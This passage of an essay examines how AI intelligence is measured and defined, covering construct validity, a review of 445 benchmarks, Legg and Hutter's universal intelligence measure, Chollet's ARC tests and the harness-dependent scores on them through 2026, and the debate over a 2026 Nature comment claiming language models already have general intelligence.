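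On Cronbach and Meehl's account, researchers work out what else should be true if the test measures the construct, and then check whether it is. If a test measures children's intelligence, its scores should rise with age, help to predict school results, agree with other intelligence tests and depend little on handwriting. Researchers can revise the theory and the test together, as the makers of thermometers did. Two common checks are whether tests of the same thing correlate and whether tests of different things correlate less. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks to 56 AI benchmarks. In Krakauer's data, school mathematics and writing code correlate at 0.90, which would look suspicious by the second check unless both draw on the same ability.

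Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, set a simpler and stricter requirement. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A test can therefore be valid under one account but not the other. It can make good predictions and still fail the stricter requirement, like Eronen's barometer, which helps to predict storms but doesn't measure them.

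If mutualism is right, an IQ test has the same defect when used as a measure of g. It may predict school results very well, but no single quantity causes the scores, so by Borsboom and colleagues' standard it doesn't measure g. It could still be a valid measure of something narrower, such as vocabulary. Similarly, nobody supposes that a single quantity, at 57 per cent of the human amount, produced GPT-5's results in all ten areas. The AGI score is better understood as an index, like the cost of living. Statisticians weight bread and rent by how much households spend on them, and nobody looks for true weights independent of that purpose. The office manager and the robot designer can each have a sensible index with different weights without disagreeing about GPT-5.

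The stricter account explains why evidence about people doesn't apply to machines. Psychologists know from testing many people that digit tests predict reasoning. In people, the two abilities correlate because they share a cause or strengthen each other. The same causes don't operate in a machine, so its score on a digit test may not predict how well it reasons.

Borsboom and colleagues' requirement may also be easier to meet with machines, because researchers can disable part of a network and run the same test again on the same model, as they did in the experiments on subject-verb agreement. A psychologist can't temporarily remove a child's working memory to see whether her reasoning score drops.

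### What 445 benchmarks set out to measure

Most benchmarks for language models don't come from psychology. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined whether benchmark makers had good reason to think their benchmarks measured what they were supposed to. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. Using a keyword search, screening with a language model and a check by hand, they narrowed these to 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered questions about each one.

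| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78% |
| Definition contested, where there was one | 48% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| Compared the benchmark with others on similar topics | 35% |
| Compared models with people | 32% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

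These figures are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference. Still, nearly every paper had at least one weakness.

Neglect of statistics is the easiest problem to understand and fix. If one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 76, the first may not be better. The 4-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily disappear or reverse with another 100 questions of the same kind.

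Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. People who build a benchmark should define what they want to measure, and measure only that. They should choose questions that represent the whole range of the task, state the limits of any data they reuse, and prepare for the questions to leak into training data. They should also compare models with proper statistics, study the models' mistakes, and argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid.

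The advice to measure only the intended ability can be hard to follow. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a set format, which some models have trouble producing. A model might fail a test of medical knowledge because it put a bracket in the wrong place. Bean and colleagues suggest testing separately whether the model can follow the format, or letting it try again.

Their first recommendation resembles the definition-first principle but is much less demanding. They want a definition of the particular ability that a benchmark tests, but don't insist that everyone accept it. Where there is no agreed definition, they suggest it can help to say what the ability isn't, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning.

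They work through one example, GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark that Krakauer also used. Its makers describe the questions as grade-school problems that need only basic arithmetic, and as a way to probe informal reasoning. The makers wrote the questions from scratch and had people check them, but kept no secret set in reserve. When other researchers wrote new questions like them, models did significantly worse, probably because the originals had leaked into the training data. The questions also require reading comprehension and correct arithmetic, and the score doesn't separate these from reasoning.

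Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school mathematics, and that anyone who treats it as a test of logical reasoning needs to explain the connection. A company that wants software to mark children's homework can therefore learn something useful from GSM8K, preferably with fresh questions, without any view about intelligence. If it wants to know whether a model reasons well, it first has to say what else a good reasoner should be able to do.

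## Definitions written for machines and the tests built on them

Because psychologists wrote their tests for people, some AI researchers have tried to define intelligence in terms that apply to programs as well as people. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) argued that until intelligence is defined more precisely, researchers trying to build generally intelligent machines will lack reliable ways to measure progress. This applies the definition-first principle to engineering. Researchers now have at least two such detailed definitions, so we can check how much each one settled.

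### Adding up every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions of intelligence by psychologists and other experts and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. After each action, the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward.

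In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, keeping both coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, problem or test can take this form. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

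Here π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. The sum covers every environment, μ, that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count most.

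Legg and Hutter needed a weighting of this kind because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. They justify theirs with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward people for following it. Anyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

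The definition gives sensible results in some easy cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions have been rewarded, and mostly repeats them, scores higher. But Legg and Hutter couldn't say how well a person would do. Much of the brain is specialised for human senses, so they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Since people are the standard example of intelligence, a low score for them would be a reason to doubt the definition.

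### Two bits that reverse a ranking

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the reference machine that runs the program. To see why this matters, suppose there are only three environments, each a game of 100 turns in which the player presses a left or a right button. A correct press earns 0.01, so a perfect game earns 1. In the game called Left, the left button is always correct, and in Right, the right button is. In Pairs, the correct presses are left, left, right, right, and so on.

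One agent, Steady, always presses left. Another, Learner, presses at random for 60 turns, which earns about 0.30. By then it has worked out the pattern and gets the remaining 40 turns right, for a total of 0.70. The table gives both agents' rewards and the length of the shortest program for each game on two imaginary reference machines.

| Game | Steady earns | Learner earns | Program length on machine A | Program length on machine B |
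|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Right | 0.00 | 0.70 | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Pairs | 0.50 | 0.70 | 3 bits | 3 bits |

A one-bit program gives its game a weight of 1/2 and a three-bit program gives a weight of 1/8. With machine A, the scores are

Steady: 1/2 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 + 1/8 × 0.5 = 0.5625

Learner: (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/8) × 0.7 = 0.525

With machine B, they are

Steady: 1/8 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 + 1/8 × 0.5 = 0.1875

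Learner: (1/8 + 1/2 + 1/8) × 0.7 = 0.525

With machine A, an agent that never learns anything counts as more intelligent than one that can learn all three games, but with machine B the ranking reverses.

Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen. They pointed out that switching machines changes the length of any shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, because one machine can run a program that imitates the other. They expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor if the reference machines were simple. But program length is an exponent in the weights, so a change of two bits, the most that any program in the example changes, multiplies or divides a weight by four.

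In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, an ideal agent of Hutter's that no computer could run. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI does. Leike and Hutter proved that if the measure uses a different machine, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to 0 while other agents score almost 1.

The proof uses an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to "hell", with no reward ever again, and any other first move leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward for ever. If a weighting gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total and shares the rest among all the others, AIXI still makes the same move and can score no more than 0.001. By a similar argument, for any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, there is a weighting that puts it almost at the top. Leike and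 Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

That is a little strong for practical use. The proofs rely on contrived reference machines, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural, and a sensible choice of machine might rank real agents much as most people would. But nobody had found a principled way to say which machines are natural. One researcher tried to rank machines by how easily they can imitate one another, and found that the equations had no solution. So people can use the formula to judge which of two agents is more intelligent only after somebody has decided which environments are simple. Two people who disagree about an AI system could both accept the formula and still disagree about which reference machine to use.

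### A definition that nobody can compute

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, no program could calculate K for every string. If one could, somebody could write a second program that goes through all strings in order, calculates K for each, and prints the first one whose K is above a million bits. This second program might be only a few thousand bits long, but it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

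Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test, and compare intelligence with randomness. A random sequence has no significant pattern, but nobody can check for every possible pattern, so people run statistical checks. If we defined randomness as passing those checks, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good reason not to define intelligence operationally.

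To turn Legg and Hutter's definition into a test, somebody would have to replace K with something a computer can calculate and try the agent in a sample of environments. The closest test they knew of was José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, in which test-takers give the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). The sequences are graded by a complexity measure that also accounts for running time. Hernández-Orallo had given the test to people, with reasonable results. Legg and Hutter's main criticism was that test-takers only complete patterns and never have to act on an environment and learn from the consequences.

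### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted a definition that would help people build tests. He argued that a machine's skill at a task reveals little about its intelligence, because its developers can raise that skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. When a person plays chess well, we can safely infer that she is intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so she must have learnt it with abilities that she could have used to learn other things, and a chess program may lack those abilities.

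Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to a system's score, which is an average over the tasks considered. Priors are the part of the solution that the system contained at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high when a good solution has to differ a lot from the simplest program that would have succeeded in training. Suppose that two systems become equally good at a task, and one needed four times as much prior knowledge and experience as the other. Other things being equal, the task adds only a quarter as much to its score.

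Chollet measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs, so his score can't be computed exactly either. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he admits from the start that part of it is subjective, because somebody has to decide how much each task is worth and what level of skill counts as success. To assess human-like intelligence, he would give high value to tasks that matter to people and none to other tasks. He wants his definition to be useful, much as Carnap thought that zoologists' narrower concept of a fish was more useful than the old one. He denies that it is the "one true" definition and doesn't expect broad agreement on it.

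The two definitions give different results in some cases. Legg and Hutter say that adding limits on computing resources to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we wouldn't consider it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They also "simply do not care" whether a machine that succeeds in a huge range of environments does so with a gigantic lookup table like Block's. But on Chollet's definition, a machine that starts with all the answers scores poorly, because it has hardly anything to learn.

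*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) instead defines intelligence as the ability to generate more examples of a concept when given some. By that definition, a system can be intelligent even if it relies on memory or has stopped learning. Ng treats learning efficiency as a separate matter. Block thought it obvious that his machine has no intelligence, and only Chollet's definition clearly supports him. Choosing between the three definitions would require a judgement about the table, or a purpose, that none of them provides.

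### The red square and the blue square

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test of 1,000 puzzles, to go with his definition. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the input grid into the output grid, then apply it to a new input. The solver gets three attempts, and only an exactly correct grid counts. The table shows a simplified version of one of Chollet's puzzles, with a single row of squares. R is a red square, B is a blue square and dots are empty squares.

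| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · · B · | · · · R B · |
| Example 2 | · R · · · B | · · · · R B |
| Example 3 | B · · · R · | B R · · · · |
| Puzzle | · B · · · R | ? |

The red square moves towards the blue one until they touch, so the answer is · B R · · ·. To see this, people need some idea of objects, movement and contact, but no language or schooling. Chollet tried to make the puzzles require only core knowledge, the basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and shapes that some developmental psychologists think humans are born with. He also kept 200 puzzles secret so that developers couldn't solve them in advance and program the answers.

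Chollet hoped that a machine as good at ARC as people are could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this hope "highly speculative" and listed several weaknesses of the test. One was that "Test validity is not established", meaning that nobody had shown that success on the puzzles predicted success at anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes a related objection, that the definition could become so closely tied to these puzzles that the benchmark measures skill at puzzles of that kind. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that everything we mean by intelligence is a matter of learning skills efficiently, but finds it hard to deny that learning them efficiently is a sign of intelligence.

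### Three versions in seven years

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the secret puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Over the next few years, language models improved on most other benchmarks but made little progress on this one. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5 per cent with a method that kept training the network during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, then became the first language models to make major progress on the puzzles.

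The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but combined several rules in one puzzle, so people took about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The best competition entry that year scored 24 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. The foundation describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of simple computer games with several levels and no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares, has a few controls, and has to discover what they do and what counts as winning. The score for each completed level depends on the number of moves:

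level score = (human moves / machine moves)²

A machine that takes 20 moves where the human baseline is 10 gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. When the foundation says that humans can solve all the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person would not score 100 per cent.

Models improved on ARC-AGI-3 much faster than on the earlier versions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reported that the same model scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's harness. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach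 100 per cent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), quoting ARC Prize, put its score on the standard setup at 70.3 per cent. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, gave 79 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

The foundation released the results of its 2026 competitions on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams had passed 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the threshold for the grand prize.

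| Version | Date | System | Standard or competition score | Score with OpenAI's setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Competition winner | 91.25% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
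| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Competition winner | 72.56% | – |

### Where the model ends

Constantin's title says that the score came from the harness, not the model. This claim has some support. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for it while they could see only three of the games. In one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent. In another, the model scored 0 with or without it. The foundation concluded that such scores largely measure the intelligence of the harness's designers. In April it announced that it would use no harness for its official scores, because a future AGI shouldn't need one.

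By September, however, the foundation's own standard harness let a model carry forward notes it had chosen to keep. This makes the rise from under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent harder to interpret, since the conditions changed as well as the models. Still, most of the improvement probably came from the model, because notes don't help a model that can't work out what to write. A setup adapted to OpenAI's models also needn't contain hints about the games, and may just let the models use abilities they already have.

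Chollet's definition applies to a "system" but leaves open whether that means the network alone, the network with its notes, or the network with everything OpenAI has built around it. The choice can affect which model looks best, as the choice of reference machine did for Steady and Learner. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points when both use the standard setup, but Astra scores higher with OpenAI's setup than Fable does with the standard one. Fable might also do better with a setup of its own.

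For most practical purposes, it makes sense to test what people will use. A company that buys a model together with its harness should want the score for the two combined. The standard setup is better for comparing models, or for finding out how much help a model needs with a new kind of task.

### What the scores led people to conclude

The foundation drew two conclusions from success on the earlier versions. One was that models like o3 had begun to show fluid intelligence, the ability to solve problems they haven't learnt to solve. It added that this ability depends on what a model already knows, and is most useful in fields where a computer can check the answers. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean could check, fits that description well.

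The other conclusion was that developers had probably trained their models on large numbers of similar puzzles, whether deliberately or not. ARC stores colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, it didn't mention ARC in the prompt or explain which number stood for which colour, but in its reasoning the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the solutions and train on them, millions of times over. Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent this if they closely resemble the public ones. The secret games in ARC-AGI-3 are therefore deliberately unlike the public ones.

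Both conclusions may be true, but the scores can't show how much each contributed. On Chollet's definition, practice on similar puzzles counts as prior knowledge or experience, so a model that needed a lot of it is less intelligent than one that reached the same score without it. An ARC score doesn't measure this practice. It is roughly the numerator of Chollet's fraction, and the test relies on the novelty of the puzzles to keep the denominator small.

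When GPT-6 Astra succeeded on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize emphasised how it had played. In posts reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), ARC Prize reported that the model surpassed human performance on 96 per cent of levels and built the most precise symbolic models of new environments that ARC Prize had seen. In one game, the model kept notes on the state of a mechanism and what each control did. Gary Marcus, who has long criticised language models and argued that AI needs such symbolic models, was impressed. He denied that the result proved AGI and said that the key question was how robust the ability was. He expected the model to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks.

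### Whether the definition changed

The foundation still describes intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, but it has changed what efficiency means as well as the test. In 2019 Chollet was concerned with efficient use of information, and mentioned computing power, time, energy and risk as other things to economise on. ARC-AGI-3 instead measures efficiency by the number of moves, so a model loses no points for reasoning at length between them. The foundation also made goal-setting one of four components of the intelligence it tests, whereas *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says that Chollet's original definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals.

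The choice of which resource to economise on makes a large difference. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. GPT-6 Astra's run with the standard harness cost $26,000, or about $470 for each of the 55 games, most of which a person can finish in a few minutes. ARC Prize plots cost beside performance on its *Leaderboard* and says that true intelligence includes solving problems efficiently. Legg and Hutter would regard the cost of a run as irrelevant to how intelligent the model is, but relevant to whether anyone should use it.

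The foundation calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target" and says that it needs new versions of the test as AI improves. Regnault similarly gave up mercury thermometers at high temperatures without changing his mind about what he wanted to measure. Sceptics could still object that a target which always moves can never be hit, but the foundation said in advance what would count as beating ARC-AGI-3. A system had to match human efficiency, on average, in private games that it was seeing for the first time. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with OpenAI's setup but not with the standard one.

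### Right answers by the wrong rule

A correct grid doesn't show which rule the solver used. In the puzzle with the red and blue squares, a program could delete the empty squares between the two colours and add the same number on the far side of the red one. It would get every row right, although no step in its procedure represents an object moving until it touches another. A tester could tell the difference by putting a green square in the gap. A solver that moves the red square until it touches something would stop it at the green one and leave any space between green and blue. The program that deletes empty squares would close that space too.

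The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks researchers need more tests of this kind. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works differently from human minds. She recommends adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, which can't explain their own thinking.

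One warning in that discussion is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. He tapped out answers with his hoof, but investigators found that he was responding to small movements his questioners made without noticing. He failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. To discover this, the investigators needed only two explanations of his success that led to different predictions, not a definition of arithmetic.

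In an interview with Riley (2026), published in March as *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Mitchell said that a mind needs something like a "world model", or several, to make sense of the world and deal with novelty. She didn't think language models had this capacity yet. She also doubted that individual humans' intelligence is all that general, and attributed much of our generality to living in societies.

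GPT-6 Astra's notes, which appeared about five months later, are evidence against her view of the models, at least for small games with fixed rules. They don't show how far the ability extends. A psychologist who studies infants might test this by changing one rule halfway through a game. A player with a usable model of the game should notice that a control no longer does what it did, and revise that part of the model without starting again.

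### What the definitions gave evaluators

Chollet's definition gave evaluators practical guidance, which was to use problems that neither the system nor its developers had seen, to state what knowledge a test assumes, and to be suspicious of skill that comes from enormous amounts of practice. A test built on these principles exposed a weakness in language models while their scores on other tests were rising quickly. Legg and Hutter's definition has been less useful for testing, but it is precise enough that Leike and Hutter could prove exactly where it depends on a choice.

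Most of the guidance in Chollet's definition comes from the distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one, which teachers and employers draw without any formula. Chollet acknowledged that ARC doesn't quantify how much generalisation its puzzles require, so the test never used the most original part of his definition.

His distinction should appeal to the mathematician who calls Claude clever but not intelligent, because it lets him admire the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and still ask what went into it. But he can't use the definition to work out how much of the proof Claude's training had already supplied.

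A model's ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't show whether the engineer should trust it with her bridge either. She needs to know whether models that learn unfamiliar games in few moves also cope better with unfamiliar structures. She could find out by giving several models bridge problems they haven't seen and comparing the results with their ARC-AGI-3 scores, without accepting anyone's definition of intelligence.

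## The 2026 claim that human-level machine intelligence is already here

Some researchers think that people can recognise general intelligence in a machine without a definition as exact as Chollet's or Legg and Hutter's. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. Their 2026 comment was titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*.

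The claim rests on an informal definition: a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It needs both breadth, across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance in each. The claim's proponents don't say how much of either is enough. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" and that we recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

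They compare general intelligence with life and health, which people also recognise without an exact definition. The comparison is fair, but it also shows the limits of this approach. Biologists agree that dogs are alive and rocks are not, but they still disagree about viruses, which have genes but can reproduce only inside a cell. Similarly, a language model resembles human beings in some ways but not in others.

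Chen and colleagues respond by asking that we judge machines by the standard we already use for people. Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, quotes Chen's summary of the argument about large language models (LLMs): "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." We can accept this without knowing what general intelligence is.

In their comment, Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three levels. A system at the first level has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. A system at the second wins gold medals in olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. A system at the third makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that the best models of early 2026 had reached the first two levels. They didn't require the third, since few people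 reach it, but said a system that reached it would leave no room for reasonable debate.

They also argue that several human features aren't necessary for intelligence. Language models don't set their own goals, but neither did the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when somebody asked. They have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't make him less intelligent. They learn slowly, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a single year. Chollet could accept the chess example and still disagree, because by his definition the two players are equally skilled but the faster learner is more intelligent.

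The philosopher Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric bias to require tasks that humans do with their bodies. They could reply that moving about isn't a cognitive task, but then somebody has to decide which tasks are cognitive. Paradigm cases don't help much with that, because people do both cognitive and non-cognitive tasks.

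### Real apples and wax ones

Chen and colleagues present their conclusion as an inference to the best explanation. They think we should treat machines the way we treat other people, whose understanding we infer from what they say and do because we can't observe it directly.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that such an inference should use everything we know, including how the behaviour came about. He can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit in a grocery shop grew on a plant, but he would need to look harder if he knew that many people had spent a long time making imitations and that he might be looking at one.

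An example with invented figures illustrates his point. Suppose that someone glancing at apples never rejects a real one and catches nine out of ten wax ones. In a shop where one apple in 10,000 is wax, an apple that passes has a 99.999 per cent chance of being real. In a workshop where half the apples are wax, ten real apples pass for every wax one, so the chance is only about 91 per cent. The same evidence can therefore justify a conclusion about a person but not about a machine, even if nobody is prejudiced.

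More evidence can make up the difference. If an apple in the workshop passes three independent checks that each catch nine out of ten wax apples, there is a 99.9 per cent chance it is real. Chen and colleagues rely on many kinds of test in roughly this way. But the calculation only works if the checks are independent, and three people looking at the same apple from across the room will probably all make the same mistake.

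Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that the evidence about language models is circular. Developers optimise the models to write as a thinking person would, and so use "the same tests to build and to evaluate the same system". This is a good objection to any test that rewards sounding right, but it is much weaker when a computer checks the result. The proof checker Lean, for example, rejects a false proof however plausible it sounds. Salvaggio accepts something close to this for programming, where he says a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

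Maudlin would still not be satisfied. He thinks that when we call others intelligent, we judge that they are doing something appropriately similar to what we do, not merely getting the same results. But he adds that we don't know how we do it. Bergen says much the same about the machines, telling Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building them. Anyone who applied Maudlin's standard would have to compare two processes that nobody can yet explain and decide how similar they must be.

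### How people told gold from pyrite

The philosopher Edward Feser made the most direct attack on the comment's method. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, an essay in Catholic World Report, he argues that we can't work out how to detect intelligence until we have said what it is, which is a version of the definition-first principle. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and concludes that he has found some may be right, but his definition can't show it, because pyrite (fool's gold) would also fit. Feser thinks Chen and colleagues' definition is similarly too broad to separate intelligence from mimicry.

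The miner's argument is bad, but he doesn't need a better definition. People could tell gold from pyrite thousands of years before anyone knew that a gold atom has 79 protons. Gold flattens when hit with a hammer, whereas pyrite shatters. Gold leaves a yellow streak when rubbed on a dark stone, and pyrite leaves a greenish-black one. A cubic centimetre of gold weighs about 19 grams, and one of pyrite about 5. None of these facts is a definition by Feser's standard, since he wants the essence of the thing, from which its other features follow. Goldsmiths still had justified tests, and they could try them on samples that everyone accepted as gold.

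Feser could answer that an imitation might pass all these tests. Tungsten is almost exactly as dense as gold, and forgers have hidden it inside gold bars, where weighing doesn't reveal it. Buyers responded by testing bars with ultrasound, because sound travels through the two metals at different speeds. So people can improve their tests without first improving their definition, as long as the imitation differs from the real thing in a way they can detect.

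Feser does not make clear where he thinks machine mimicry differs from real intelligence. He says that AI programs respond to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, and that this is why people can trick them into mistakes. Testers can check that prediction. But he also says that if developers corrected the mistakes, the result would only be a more convincing simulation. On that view, no performance could count as evidence of intelligence, and the comparison with pyrite no longer helps him, because pyrite shatters in a test that gold survives.

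Feser also argues that we already know how the machines work. However good the illusionists Penn and Teller become, we know they aren't doing magic, because they use sleight of hand. The argument works for magic only because "magic" means something that ordinary methods can't produce. Feser would have to show that "intelligence" excludes computation in the same way, and he can't show this by pointing out that the machines work by computation.

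Feser defines intelligence in terms of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. The mathematician who considers Claude intelligent could accept this definition and cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example. Feser would deny that Claude has any concepts, so the two would agree on the definition of intelligence but disagree about what a concept is.

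Feser makes a stronger objection when he says that Chen and colleagues give no criterion for how far a system can depart from the human case and still count as intelligent. Someone who claimed that a stone was intelligent couldn't defend the claim by saying that intelligent things needn't be built like us. The stone is easy to exclude because it doesn't reach even the first level of evidence, but harder cases would need the criterion Feser asks for.

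### Whether AGI has been redefined

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the comment changes the subject. They say AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, citing Legg and Hutter's definition and the work of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In their view, people have since weakened the term, sometimes for commercial reasons. Some now use it to mean good benchmark results, and others to mean the ability to do a large share of economically useful work.

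They are right that the term's meaning has changed, as Musser also describes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. But they also insist that the process behind a machine's answers matters, and the older definition doesn't support this. Legg and Hutter's definition depends only on how well an agent achieves its goals, so a machine that met it by unhuman means would qualify.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to another change in Chen and colleagues' wording, from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". People may take a machine with general intelligence to be about as versatile as an ordinary person. But the second phrase has its own history, and people who hear that AGI has arrived may expect it to take over most office jobs.

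Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* defended the stronger wording earlier, by comparing language models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could follow instructions in sequence, in loops and with conditions, which its predecessors couldn't. On this argument, later AI systems will improve on the early models as later computers improved on ENIAC, but the early models already have the essential property, generality.

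The comparison with ENIAC is less helpful than it looks, because people can call ENIAC general-purpose with confidence thanks to an exact account of what a general-purpose computer is, much of which Turing supplied. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran notes that Turing had a clear idea of a universal computing machine, one that can do whatever any other such machine can do when given a description of it, but doubts that Turing would have applied the same idea to intelligence. Easwaran thinks the important step in Chen and colleagues' comment is the assumption that humans have general intelligence. They mention the view that nobody has it and call it coherent and interesting, but set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI.

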